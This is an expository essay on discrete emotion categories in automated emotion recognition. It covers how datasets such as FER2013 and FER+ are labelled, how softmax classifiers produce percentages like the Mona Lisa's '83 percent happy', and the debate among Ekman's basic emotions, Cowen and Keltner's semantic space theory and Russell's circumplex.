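# Discrete emotion categories in automated emotion recognition, and what they let a model report about a person

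## How an emotion classifier arrives at a label

Automated emotion recognition uses software to infer an emotion from a person's face, voice or writing. Most systems are classifiers. Developers choose a short list of emotions in advance, usually six or seven, and the software picks the one that best fits the input. In an often-repeated early example from December 2005, researchers at the University of Amsterdam ran such a program on a reproduction of the Mona Lisa. Deseret News (2005) reported that the program rated the face 83 percent happy, 9 percent disgusted, 6 percent fearful, 2 percent angry, less than 1 percent neutral and 0 percent surprised.

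The researchers analyzed the Mona Lisa as a bit of fun. Their method compares a face with the same person's face at rest. No picture of Lisa del Giocondo at rest exists, so Nicu Sebe, who led the work, blended the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry as a substitute. He also tried the software on the T-shirt portrait of Che Guevara, which it classified as mostly sad, and on the figure in Munch's *The Scream*, which it classified as more surprised than frightened. In The Christian Science Monitor's *What if your laptop knew how you felt?*, he conceded that calling Mona Lisa "happy" was not accurate science. He preferred to say that she displays a mixture, and *The sulk behind the smile of the 'Mona Lisa'* (Connor, 2005) quotes him as saying that everyone's face shows "a blend of different emotions".

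The Mona Lisa's score of 83 percent happy could refer to any of three things. *Felt emotion* is what a person experiences, *shown expression* is what the face or voice does, and *perceived emotion* is what an observer judges. According to the Deseret News story, she smiled because she was happy, which is a claim about what the sitter felt five hundred years ago. Sebe describes what the face displays. The figure might also represent how readily an onlooker would call the face happy.

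For some purposes the difference hardly matters. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors to open for a grin, as Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) recounts, and an employee who grins in a foul mood still gets in. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know the mood. When Sebe, Lew and colleagues (2006), in *Authentic facial expression analysis*, set out to film real feelings, they hid a camera in a video kiosk that played film trailers, and then had to interview the viewers to learn what each had felt. Some of the 28 students in the resulting database had looked sad when they were happy. (The researchers offer this as an impression and give no count.)

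Observers can miss a feeling in writing too. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labeled their own emotions, and three outsiders labeled the same messages. For admiration, fear and relief, more than 70% of the labels came from the participant alone.

Most training labels record perceived emotion. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of 167 studies, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) note that annotators for the major face benchmarks assign labels from the behaviour they can see, and the survey uses a separate term for attempts to infer the hidden state behind it. One exception is *Persona-E²* (2026), a text dataset for which 36 readers reported how they themselves would feel on reading each of 3,111 events. Acted recordings are labelled with the emotion the director requested, which, like a listener's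 judgement, is not a report of what the speaker felt. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) compared requested emotions with listeners' judgements in Emozionalmente, a corpus of acted Italian speech, and found that single listeners named the requested emotion 66.4 percent of the time.

### The pipeline

The first step is to collect training data. The makers of FER2013, one of the most used face datasets, combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age and ethnicity, and ran nearly 600 Google image searches (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013, *Challenges in Representation Learning*). They kept the first thousand images from each search. People then removed the wrongly labelled images, and the organisers sorted the 184 words into seven classes. Each original FER2013 label therefore comes from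 a search term that a person checked. Of the 35,887 images, 8,989 are labelled happiness and 547 disgust, so a network trains on about sixteen happy faces for every disgusted one.

Annotators then label the examples using a *label set*, the fixed list of classes from which a classifier must choose. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues had crowd workers relabel the FER2013 images to create FER+. Ten people looked at each face, and each had to pick exactly one of eight words. Psychologists call it a *forced choice* when a judge must take one word from a given list. Workers who labelled video clips for *Enhancing Ambiguous Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition with Soft Label-based Data Augmentation* (2025) were told to "choose the correct category". The two annotators of subtitle text in *Emotion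 Recognition in Signers* (2025) could give each sentence only one of seven labels, with "neutral" for a sentence that had no obvious emotion.

Ten annotators rarely all choose the same emotion for an image, but a standard classifier is trained on one label per image, so the dataset's makers use the most common answer. If six annotators choose happiness, three surprise and one neutral, the image goes into the training set as happiness. This is a *hard label*, whereas a *soft label* would keep the proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

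The reliability of the winning class depends on how many workers label each image. Barsoum and colleagues first accepted a label as soon as two workers agreed, but found the quality poor. They then had ten workers label each of 10,000 images, treated the majority label as correct, and checked how often smaller panels chose it. Panels of three matched it about 46 percent of the time, panels of five 67 percent, and panels of seven over 80 percent. These figures can only measure agreement with a larger panel.

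Some items have no majority label. DFEW is a set of film clips with ten votes each. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) reports that at least six annotators agreed on 12,059 of its 16,372 clips, which leaves about a quarter without a strict majority. Giordano and colleagues had five listeners per recording and broke ties by choosing the class that came first in the numbering. They disclose this, and any rule would have been arbitrary, but the resulting labels look the same as unanimous ones in the training data.

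Then the network learns. Barsoum and colleagues fed theirs a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, passed it through ten layers that pick out visual patterns and two that combine them, and got a raw score for each of the eight classes. Raw scores can be any size, negative ones included. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one. If the scores are z₁ to z_K for K classes, the number for class k is

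$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier might give four classes raw scores of 3.73 for happy, 1.50 for disgusted, 1.10 for fearful and 0 for angry. Raising e to each score gives 41.7, 4.48, 3.00 and 1, which add up to about 50.2. Dividing each by that total gives 0.83, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.02. The scores are invented to match the percentages reported for the Mona Lisa. The percentages depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to all four would leave them unchanged. The output therefore cannot show that none of the classes fits.

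Training pushes these numbers towards the labels. For each image, the training program computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which for a hard label is minus the natural logarithm of the number the network gave to the labelled class. If the annotators called the face above happy, the penalty is −ln 0.83, or about 0.19. If they called it disgusted, it is −ln 0.09, or about 2.41. The program adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, and goes through the whole dataset many times.

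Finally, the system reports the class with the highest number. This step is older than deep learning. Cohen, Sebe and colleagues (2003), in *Facial expression recognition from video sequences*, measured twelve facial movements, such as the lifting of a cheek or a mouth corner, and used Bayesian networks (a kind of probabilistic model) to find the most likely class. They observed that the systems of the 1990s all extract some features and then return "one of the preselected emotion categories". Newer models that write in sentences often end with a single category too. In an example from *Facial-R1* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, is asked what emotions it perceives in a face. It describes relaxed eyebrows and a calm demeanour and then answers "neutral", although the dataset's label is contempt.

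Sebe and colleagues noted in 2006 that most, perhaps all, existing face databases consisted of people performing expressions on request. If the software that rated the Mona Lisa 83 percent happy learned from such material, the figure measures how strongly the painted face resembled performed happiness, compared with five other performed expressions and a blank face. A network trained on FER+ would measure resemblance to faces that crowd workers labeled happy. In neither case did anyone record what the people in the images felt.

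### Where the list came from

The words on the list come from the psychologist Paul Ekman, and *Labels and Emotions* (Campolo, 2026) traces how they got from his laboratory into machine learning. Ekman built on the work of Silvan Tomkins, who held that human beings inherit a small number of distinct emotional responses and that the face shows them most sensitively. In a 1969 study, Ekman and his colleagues went through 3,000 posed photographs, kept those they thought showed one pure emotion, and showed these to people in the United States, Brazil, Japan and Papua New Guinea. Viewers picked one word for each photograph from a list of six: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and "disgust-contempt". Later versions of the list have plain disgust. Ekman's theory holds that these *basic emotions* are innate and distinct from one another. The theory has long been disputed, but the design of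 the experiment mattered more for the history of software. Each photograph was matched to one word from a short list, and Campolo argues that this translates directly into an objective for a classifier.

Ekman also produced a second vocabulary, which leaves out emotion words. An early scoring scheme from 1971 matched facial movements to emotions largely by intuition; the researchers describe "checking our hypotheses with a mirror and by looking at each other". By the end of the decade, Ekman and Wallace Friesen had replaced it with the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, which describes any facial movement using 44 *action units*, each a coded muscle movement recorded without naming an emotion. A FACS coder who sees the inner corners of the eyebrows rise and draw together writes down units 1 and 4. Ekman and his colleagues kept the further claim that this combination goes with sadness in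 separate dictionaries that match codes to emotions.

FACS was laborious to use. In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation, Ekman estimated that a minute of video took an hour to code and that a coder needed about a hundred hours of training. The report covered a meeting between emotion researchers and computer scientists, including Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, and Thomas Huang, a specialist in computer vision. It describes a network that would take a face of 30 by 30 pixels as 900 numbers and learn to label it by correcting its own errors, which is still a fair outline of how these systems work. It also criticises the lack of a shared database of labelled faces, a gap that the Cohn–Kanade collection of 2000 helped to fill. Huang later wrote the 2003 and 2006 papers with Sebe, which closely links Ekman's meeting to the Mona Lisa analysis.

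Valstar and Pantic, in *Biologically vs. Logic Inspired Encoding of Facial Actions and Emotions in Video*, divide the field into programs that recognise the six emotional expressions and programs that recognise action units. Emotion labels are cheaper to collect than action unit labels. Barsoum and colleagues put the cost of having a crowd worker name the emotion in a face at one or two US cents, orders of magnitude below FACS coding, and the task requires no training.

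### Two lists of seven

A product description that mentions "seven emotions" may mean Ekman's six plus contempt, which he later counted as an emotion. It may also mean the six plus "neutral", which is the absence of an emotion, or at least of a visible one. FER2013 uses the second list. Some datasets include both contempt and neutral, making eight classes. The table's figures for JAFFE, RAF-DB and AffectNet come from *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025), and those for the extended Cohn–Kanade set, CK+, come from *OpenAHBU* (2026).

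| Dataset | Material | Label set |
|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | Ten Japanese women performing expressions | Six expressions |
| CK+ | 593 posed sequences from 123 people, each starting from a neutral face | Six plus contempt, with neutral from the opening frames |
| FER2013 | 35,887 images from web searches | Six plus neutral |
| FER+ | The FER2013 images, relabelled | Six plus contempt and neutral |
| RAF-DB | 29,672 images | Six plus neutral |
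| AffectNet | About 300,000 hand-labelled images | Six plus contempt and neutral |
| DFEW | 16,372 film clips | Six plus neutral |
| Emozionalmente | 6,902 acted Italian utterances | Six plus neutral |

The first list has no neutral class, so a system that uses it must assign an emotion to every face, even a neutral one. The second has no contempt class, so a system that uses it must give a sneer some other label. Even when both classes are available, a system can fail to recognize most examples of the rarer one. The best network in the FER+ experiments classified 54 percent of the contempt images as neutral and 4 percent as contempt, which Barsoum and colleagues attributed to the small number of contempt examples in training.

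### Valence, arousal and the word "emotion"

Some datasets, such as AffectNet, also include continuous ratings of *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and *arousal*, how activated or calm it is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, while distress involves as much arousal as excitement but is unpleasant. *Core affect* is a person's momentary state described by these two ratings alone, without an emotion label.

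Ekman's categories and the two scales rest on different ideas of what an emotion is, a question researchers have not settled. Sebe and colleagues wrote in 2006 that emotion had no precise, generally agreed definition. In The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), 13 experts gave no common answer to the question. According to Rust's encyclopedia entry *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (2026), researchers broadly agree that emotions, moods and related states all have valence, but agree on little else. In one popular textbook, an emotion consists of a change in the body, a behaviour and a feeling. Some researchers would reserve the word for states that a person consciously experiences. Others would drop "emotion" as a scientific category, while granting that fear and anger are real and need explaining.

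Rust raises a problem that applies to every dataset in the table. A memory researcher can write a test with right and wrong answers, but emotion has no such outside standard. Only the person concerned knows how disgusted or excited they are, yet the labels in these datasets mostly come from other people.

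## The case for emotion categories

A short set of labels would be easy to justify if emotions came in a few distinct types, each with its own outward sign. Ekman thought they did, and in 1992 he listed nine characteristics of a basic emotion. By his account, people everywhere signal the emotion in the same way, other primates show something similar, the body changes in a pattern specific to it, the same sorts of event provoke it in every culture, and the signal and bodily changes occur together. The emotion also starts quickly, ends soon, follows from an automatic judgement of the situation, and arises without being chosen.

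When a car swerves towards a cyclist, her eyes widen and her heart races before she has time to think, and the reaction is over in a few seconds. Fear of this sort easily meets the criteria. Ekman thought love did not, and called it a "plot", meaning something longer in which many emotions occur. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, shorten the definition to "brief, unbidden, pancultural functional states". "Functional" means that each emotion prepares a person for a problem our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as a rival or a crying infant.

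Emotion recognition software depends above all on each emotion having a distinctive signal, because an emotion could be innate, universal and useful without producing anything a camera could detect.

### Evidence from faces, bodies and brains

The best-known evidence comes from the highlands of New Guinea, where Ekman and Friesen told villagers a short story for each of six emotions and asked which of three photographs fitted it. Children and adults chose the expected face between 80 and 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing, according to *Mapping the passions*, a Berkeley dissertation (Cowen, 2019). *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that the researchers also asked villagers to pose for scenarios ("show me what you would look like if your child had died"), and that Americans recognised the poses with high accuracy.

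Cowen counts 140 replications of the basic result. Keltner and Cordaro put typical accuracy in recognition studies of this kind at 55 to 70 percent, compared with 12.5 to 25 percent expected by chance.

People in very different places sort posed photographs into the same six emotion categories. This is decent support for a six-class system that sorts posed photographs, because the system copies a real human skill. It reproduces only the emotion that people perceive in the photographs. Critics add that making people choose from a fixed list inflates agreement, and Keltner and Cordaro accept the point.

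Ekman's criteria also predict differences inside the body and the brain. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes how neuroscientists first tried to link each emotion to a brain region, such as fear to the amygdala. When that failed, they looked for patterns of activity spread over many regions. In 2016 Saarimäki and colleagues reported that they could use such patterns to distinguish all six basic emotions, and that the patterns held across people and across ways of provoking the emotion.

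I would not use brain-scan studies as evidence that there are exactly six emotion categories. Researchers who sort scans into six groups can show that those groups differ from one another, but a seventh they never tested could differ just as much. A survey that Ekman published in 2016 has a similar weakness. It reports that 88 percent of emotion researchers agreed that there was compelling evidence for universals "in any aspect of emotion", which is an easy statement to agree with because it is so broad.

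### Emotions as natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping, such as gold, that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. Carroll Izard, who like Ekman built on Tomkins's work, defended basic emotions as natural kinds in *Basic Emotions, Natural Kinds, Emotion Schemas, and a New Paradigm* (2007). But he distinguished them from *emotion schemas*, in which a basic feeling has become combined with learned thoughts and judgements. One person's anger at an insult to her family and another's anger at a cancelled train would share a feeling and differ in nearly everything else. He also considered his theory compatible with approaches that describe emotion by broad dimensions.

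On Izard's account, the label "anger" can be true of both people while leaving out most of what is going on in either. His list also differs from the one most software uses. *The Role of Affect Spin* gives his six emotions as interest, joy, sadness, anger, disgust and fear, with no surprise. His "new paradigm" also assumes that emotion is continual, so a neutral class would rarely apply. Ekman's view fits "six plus neutral" much better because he treats emotions as brief episodes with gaps between them.

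The philosophers Andrea Scarantino and Paul Griffiths offer a more cautious defence in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*. They write that the worst thing that can happen to a scientific category is that nothing in the world corresponds to it, as with phlogiston, the substance eighteenth-century chemists invented to explain burning. They don't think this is true of "anger". In their view, some forms of anger and fear are biologically basic, though the everyday words also cover other forms. An annotator who picks "anger" from a list is using the everyday word, so the label may refer to a form that isn't basic.

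### The revised theory

Much of the revision has come from the theory's own supporters, among them Dacher Keltner, Daniel Cordaro and Jessica Tracy. They first objected that only six emotions seemed to have clear signals because researchers had looked only for signals that a still photograph could capture. Darwin had described the expressions of more than forty states, often as sequences of movement that also involved the rest of the body.

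Keltner and Cordaro found evidence of distinct expressions for 24 states once researchers included voice, gaze, posture, touch and music as well as the face. People show pride with a smile, a head tilted back and an expanded chest, and embarrassment with a controlled smile and lowered head and eyes. Gratitude seems to have no distinct facial or vocal expression, but people can convey it to a stranger by briefly touching their arm.

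Cowen reports that, judged by muscle movements alone, an embarrassed face is closest to the prototype for happiness, an awed face to the one for surprise, and a contemptuous face to the one for disgust. Human observers readily tell these emotions apart. A face classifier with six classes, none of them embarrassment, would probably label an embarrassed person happy, and nothing in its output would show the mistake.

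The revised theory also ties each emotion less closely to any single expression. In Keltner's early work on embarrassment, most people looked down, lowered their heads and smiled awkwardly, while some touched their faces and some shrugged. The more of the typical features a display contained, the more reliably strangers recognised it. On this account, an emotion has a prototypical expression, and real cases vary around it. Keltner and Cordaro say that no set of muscle movements corresponds one-to-one with a feeling. The association is probabilistic, and for the face it is weak, with correlations they estimate at about .25 to .40 in Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues' *Debate* (2015).

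Culture accounts for part of the variation in expression. Cordaro asked people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to express 22 emotions without words, after hearing a situation that fitted each one. His team coded more than 5,500 expressions with an enlarged version of FACS and found a core pattern for every emotion that was shared by all five countries. Awe, for instance, tended to involve widened eyes, a smile and an upward movement of the head. According to Cowen's summary, about half of a person's expressive behaviour was common to all five groups and a quarter was specific to their culture.

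Cordaro's recognition test was harder than the one in New Guinea. People in ten countries read a one-sentence story for each of 18 emotions and then chose among four photographs or "none of the above". One wrong photograph always showed whichever of the original six emotions looked most like the target. The other two showed pleasant emotions if the target was pleasant and unpleasant ones if it was unpleasant. For most emotions, people picked the target more often than the 20 percent expected from guessing, but they recognized some, such as boredom, much more easily than others, such as interest. Keltner and Cordaro call these differences "gradients of recognition" and think the old yes-or-no argument over whether expressions are universal should stop.

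In the debate they gave up the word "basic", preferring "well studied". When an interviewer pointed out that they had stopped using it, they answered that all emotions probably have distinct profiles and some evolutionary function, so it was hard to see what a non-basic emotion would be. The word is still in use, however. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) take what they call a basic emotion approach to awe, which was never among the six, and trace its expression through the mouth, gaze, voice and tilt of the head.

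Keltner and Cordaro acknowledge a gap in the evidence for twenty-odd emotions. In almost all the studies, people either recognise an expression or produce one on request, and very few studies record what people do while they are feeling something. Few had tested whether combining face, voice and posture improves recognition, although the theory predicts that it should. As it stands, the revised theory supports having categories, but it doesn't support a system that reads seven of them from single frames of a face, because the list is too short and a single frame leaves out most of the signal.

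### Semantic space theory

Theorists had arrived at different numbers of emotions. Tomkins listed nine, and *The Neural Mechanism Underlying Cognitive and Emotional Processes in Creativity* cites research on facial movements that reduces the six basic emotions to four, because fear shares raised eyebrows with surprise and anger shares a wrinkled nose with disgust. Alan Cowen, another of Keltner's students, proposed to get the number from large collections of people's judgements instead. He calls the result a *semantic space*, a map of the meanings people give to their feelings or to other people's expressions.

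Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* defines a semantic space of emotion by three properties. Dimensionality is the number of different kinds of emotion in the space. Distribution is whether actual cases form tight clusters or spread out between those kinds. Conceptualization is the vocabulary that best describes the space, which might be words such as "awe" or ratings such as valence. In older debates, researchers who believed in separate categories usually also believed in few categories and sharp boundaries, but none of these beliefs requires the others.

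The main test is Cowen and Keltner (2017), *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, which used 2,185 short videos, most a few seconds long, from sites such as Reddit and Tumblr. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* explains that the researchers took 34 emotions named by earlier theorists and searched for material that might evoke each one. The clips included births, weddings, accidents, spiders and sunsets.

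In all, 853 English-speaking Americans took part. One group ticked every emotion that applied out of the 34. Another described what they felt in their own words, and a third rated the clips on 14 nine-point scales, including valence and arousal. Nine people rated each clip on the scales, and between nine and 17 rated it on the categories, according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, which reuses the data.

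To count the kinds of emotion, Cowen and Keltner used a method called split-half canonical correlation analysis. They divided the raters of each clip into two halves. Call the first half's answers X and the second half's Y. Each is a table with a row for every clip and a column for every emotion, and each cell holds the share of raters who ticked that emotion. The method then looks for a weighted combination of emotions in X that rises and falls across the clips in step with a combination in Y:

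$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xa,\ Yb)$$

Here a and b are lists of 34 weights. After finding the best pair, the method finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A pattern reflects something the clips reliably do to people if two separate groups of viewers produce it for the same clips, and is noise if only one group does. Cowen and Keltner also compared the categories viewers ticked with the words that different viewers chose freely.

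Cowen and Keltner concluded that short videos reliably evoked at least 27 varieties of feeling, including nostalgia, awkwardness, craving and relief. For each video, more than half of the viewers reported the same category, according to Anwar's UC Berkeley press release, *Researchers Pinpoint 27 States of Emotion*. The categories blended gradually into one another, from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and from calmness to the appreciation of beauty to awe.

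Cowen then repeated the exercise with other material. When a study covered two countries, the last column of the table counts only the varieties found in both.

| What people judged | Items | Judges | Emotion words offered | Varieties found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own feelings after short videos | 2,185 | 853 in the US | 34 | 27 |
| Own feelings after music | 2,168 | 1,591 in the US, about 1,260 in China | 28 | 13 |
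| Emotion in wordless sounds such as sighs and shrieks | 2,032 | 1,105 in the US | 30 | 24 |
| Emotion in photographs of faces and bodies | 1,500 | 1,794 in the US | 28 | 28 |
| Emotion in tone of voice | 2,519 | 1,969 in the US, 376 in India | 30 | 12 |

Valence and arousal describe an emotion with only two numbers, but they put anger and fear close together because both are unpleasant and agitated, while viewers keep them apart. Cowen and Keltner tested how well each kind of description predicted the other. The 34 categories largely predicted the ratings on the 14 scales, but the scales did much worse at predicting the categories. Valence and arousal alone captured 29.1 percent of what viewers reliably reported with the full set of categories.

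The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since 34 answers can carry more information than 14, and far more than two. Cowen's cross-cultural results are harder to explain that way. If "joy" and "fear" were learned interpretations of a more basic sense of pleasantness, people in different countries should agree more about pleasantness than about joy. With music, he found nearly the reverse. In a set of 327 pieces chosen to vary in valence and arousal, one country's category judgements predicted the other country's valence ratings better than the first country's own valence ratings did. He suggests that listeners may register something like triumph first and then judge how pleasant it is.

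This evidence does not justify using only six categories. When Cowen tried to predict the full set of reports from the six basic emotions, he got 30.2 percent for the videos and 28.0 percent for the photographs of faces, about the same as with valence and arousal. He had given each item a hard label, the one basic emotion that most raters chose, so these figures are a nearly direct estimate of how much a six-class dataset preserves when it keeps only the majority vote. Soft labels over the same six words would presumably preserve more, though he gives no number. Cowen concedes that if a researcher can have only six categories, "the Basic 6 are good categories to choose from". I think this is the best argument for the standard list in his work, though a modest one.

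Alan Cowen also has a commercial interest in the question. He founded Hume AI, which builds software to interpret the voice. The company's publications page lists his later work with Keltner under the name semantic space theory.

### The objection and the reply

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University and a leading critic of basic emotion theory, published a comment on the 27 categories in 2018 with Zulqarnain Khan, Jennifer Dy and Dana Brooks. They liked the scale of the study and that each viewer saw only a sample of the clips, which makes the results more likely to hold for other clips. Their main objection was that viewers answered yes or no to a checklist of 34 emotion words that the researchers had picked beforehand. They argued that analysing those answers measures how well people's reports conform to the chosen words, and cannot discover whether emotions fall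 into categories. They wanted every emotion rated on a continuous scale, and the ratings analysed by a conventional method with no categories built in.

They also pointed out that Cowen and Keltner had analysed averages. People differ in how many emotion words they use and how finely they use them, so a structure in the average need not exist in any one person. They also asked how much the cases within a category vary. Someone who is angry may be preparing to attack, may feel beaten, or may even enjoy the anger, and the word "angry" alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

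Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, answered that canonical correlation analysis is a discovery method, because researchers don't specify in advance how many patterns it should find. They also had good reason to avoid the conventional rule, recommended by Barrett and her colleagues, of keeping only components that account for more variation than a single item does (an eigenvalue greater than 1). Suppose viewers reliably report awe for certain clips, and awe varies independently of every other emotion. Awe then forms a component with one item in it, which the rule discards. Split-half analysis keeps it because two groups of viewers agree about it.

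They also objected that they had never claimed to find 27 clusters. They had found 27 dimensions along which reports can vary, and had described the spread of reports along them as "neither simply clustered nor uniform". The correction is fair, but it makes their findings a weaker basis for the classifier, whose classes are the kind of separate groups they say they did not find.

I think each side is partly right about the method. The analysis can drop words that viewers don't use consistently, and in the table it reduced 28 words for music to 13 varieties. But it can't add a variety that no word on the list describes, and it kept all 28 words for the photographs, so the true number there may be higher. The freely chosen words give some independent support. The reply doesn't address the averaging, which seems to me the more serious objection to using these categories on a single person. If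 a clip reliably evokes awe in a dozen viewers taken together, we still learn little about the viewer who ticked "boredom".

### The practical case

Engineers have reasons for using categories that do not depend on any of this. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues against categorical labels, so its list of their advantages is more persuasive than a supporter's would be.

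People already know roughly what "angry" and "sad" mean, so annotators and developers share a vocabulary without training, which keeps labeling costs low. Fixed classes also let researchers compare systems by testing them on the same images with the same seven labels and giving each a percentage score. Speech researchers credit much of their field's progress to benchmarks of this kind. Categorical models often do better than models that predict continuous scales when training data are scarce or the emotion is faint. They also make it easier to combine face, voice and text, since the predictions from each can be counted as votes for a class.

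Driver monitoring and call-centre software have to act on their output. A category such as "angry" can trigger a rule directly. A valence of 3.1 and an arousal of 7.4 can trigger one too, but someone has to choose the thresholds on the two scales and justify them.

These advantages are real, and they are the best arguments for the seven-class systems now in use. The benchmark argument supports the existing seven categories because earlier work used them. A developer who adds embarrassment to the list loses the ability to compare results with nearly all of that work.

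However, emotion categories give classifiers less of a shared vocabulary than they seem to. Larsen and colleagues ran three ready-made classifiers, one each for text, voice and face, on the same recorded utterances from a widely used set of acted conversations. All three gave the same answer for 4.18 percent of the utterances, and each gave a different answer for 54 percent. The classifiers had been trained on different datasets, and some of the face data were faulty, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Still, labels like "sad" evidently did not mean the same thing across the three systems.

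The need for action is also no reason to prefer these seven words to others. A call centre that sends angry callers to a supervisor needs only two classes, angry and not angry. A developer of driver monitoring might care about drowsiness, which no version of the basic list contains, and have no use for disgust.

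## The case that emotion is continuous or constructed

The best-known alternative to a list of emotions does include drowsiness. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle, with arousal at the top, sleepiness at the bottom, pleasure on the right and misery on the left. He disagreed with most researchers, who had concluded from mood questionnaires that sadness, anxiety, anger, elation and a few other feelings vary independently. Tomkins, Izard and Ekman had built the same assumption into their theories. Taken literally, it means that knowing a person is sad doesn't help predict whether they are also elated.

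### Feelings in a circle

Russell's circle has eight feelings, one every 45 degrees. Anticlockwise from the right, they are pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. Valence increases from left to right and arousal from bottom to top, so excitement, at the upper right, is both pleasant and activated. Russell took the name *circumplex* from statistics. Feelings that people tend to report together are close to each other on the circle, and feelings that exclude each other are on opposite sides.

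He first checked whether other people would arrange the words as he had. He gave 36 students the eight words and asked them to place opposite feelings across the circle from each other and similar ones side by side. Ten students produced his exact order. Eight words can be arranged in a circle in 2,520 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so a random guess would very rarely match his.

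The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories, and Russell turned the results into positions on the circle. Each student's choice counts as one step in the direction of the chosen category, and the word's angle is the direction of all the steps added together:

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_k n_k \sin\theta_k,\ \sum_k n_k \cos\theta_k\Big)$$

Here n_k is the number of students who put the word in category k, θ_k is that category's angle, and atan2 gives a point's angle from its vertical and horizontal coordinates. For "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, eight excitement, two arousal and five contentment. Their choices sum to 30.2 horizontally and 4.1 vertically, which gives an angle of 7.8 degrees. Most students put "angry" under arousal and "afraid" under distress. The same calculation places "angry" at about 99 degrees and "afraid" a little below 120, less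 than 20 degrees apart.

A second group of 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the 28 words into four piles, then into seven, ten and thirteen. A scaling program then mapped the words, placing them close together if students had often put them in the same pile. The misfit between map and piles, called stress, fell from .288 with one dimension to .073 with two, but only to .053 with three. Russell therefore kept two dimensions, and the words again formed a ring with anger and fear close together.

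Both exercises concern what words mean. To study feelings, Russell asked 343 students to rate how well hundreds of adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. Two dimensions accounted for 45.8 percent of the variation in the 28 words. When he allowed five, "angry" and "annoyed" formed a dimension of their own, and "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid" formed another. The three extra dimensions added only 13.1 percentage points, and he kept to two. That choice is reasonable for a general map of mood, but telling whether a person is frightened or angry requires the dimensions he left out.

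### What separates fear from anger

Russell started with three dimensions. As a graduate student, he and his adviser, Albert Mehrabian, described how places affect people's emotions in terms of pleasure, arousal and *dominance*, which is roughly how far a person feels in control. Russell's circumplex keeps only the first two. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016), he explained that a person can feel good or bad, energised or tired, for no reason they can name, but that dominance is "one's appraised power relative to external circumstances" and so makes sense only in relation to the outside world.

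A motorist may be afraid while another car forces her off the road and angry once it has gone. Her pulse and displeasure could be much the same at both moments, but the threat and what she can do about it have changed.

Dominance does distinguish anger from fear, but it overlaps so much with valence that the difference is easy to miss. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) assigns values for valence, arousal and dominance to the 27 emotion categories of GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments. Dominance correlated with valence at .96, so valence accounts for all but about 8 percent of the variation in dominance. The paper then removes the part of dominance that valence predicts. The remainder is positive for annoyance (+0.10), anger (+0.06) and disgust (+0.04), and negative for fear (−0.04) and nervousness (−0.08). These signs are as expected, but the differences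 are small and describe categories of text rather than people's states.

Researchers still disagree about how many dimensions there are. In *The Structure of Current Affect*, Barrett and Russell (1999) described affect with two. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* examined emotion words in three languages, using 144 features that covered six components of emotion, and reported that four dimensions were needed: pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability, in order of importance. The two counts partly measure different things, since a word such as "fear" conveys information about a situation as well as a feeling. But a classifier's labels are also emotion words, so a system that replaces them with valence and arousal loses the control dimension, which ranked ahead of arousal.

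Engineers who want to restore dominance have few ratings to train on. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) notes that anger and disgust overlap on the valence–arousal plane and that dominance separates them better. The paper reports finding no valence–arousal dataset that included dominance, so it estimates it. The method calculates how plausible each emotion is, given an image's valence and arousal, and weights each emotion's typical dominance accordingly. Because the estimate depends entirely on valence and arousal, it cannot separate an angry face from a disgusted face when both have the same values.

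### Core affect

Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, conceded that his circumplex did not adequately explain how fear, jealousy, anger and shame differ, or how observers tell them apart. He kept its two dimensions, valence and arousal, but used them to describe core affect, a person's momentary position on both, which is simpler than emotion. In his account, core affect is much like feeling warm or cold. People can notice it whenever they like, and they can feel it without knowing the cause. It need not be about anything, whereas anger is usually directed at someone.

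He also separated core affect from the judgement that something is pleasant. For example, a depressed patient may agree that a sunset is beautiful but feel no better for seeing it.

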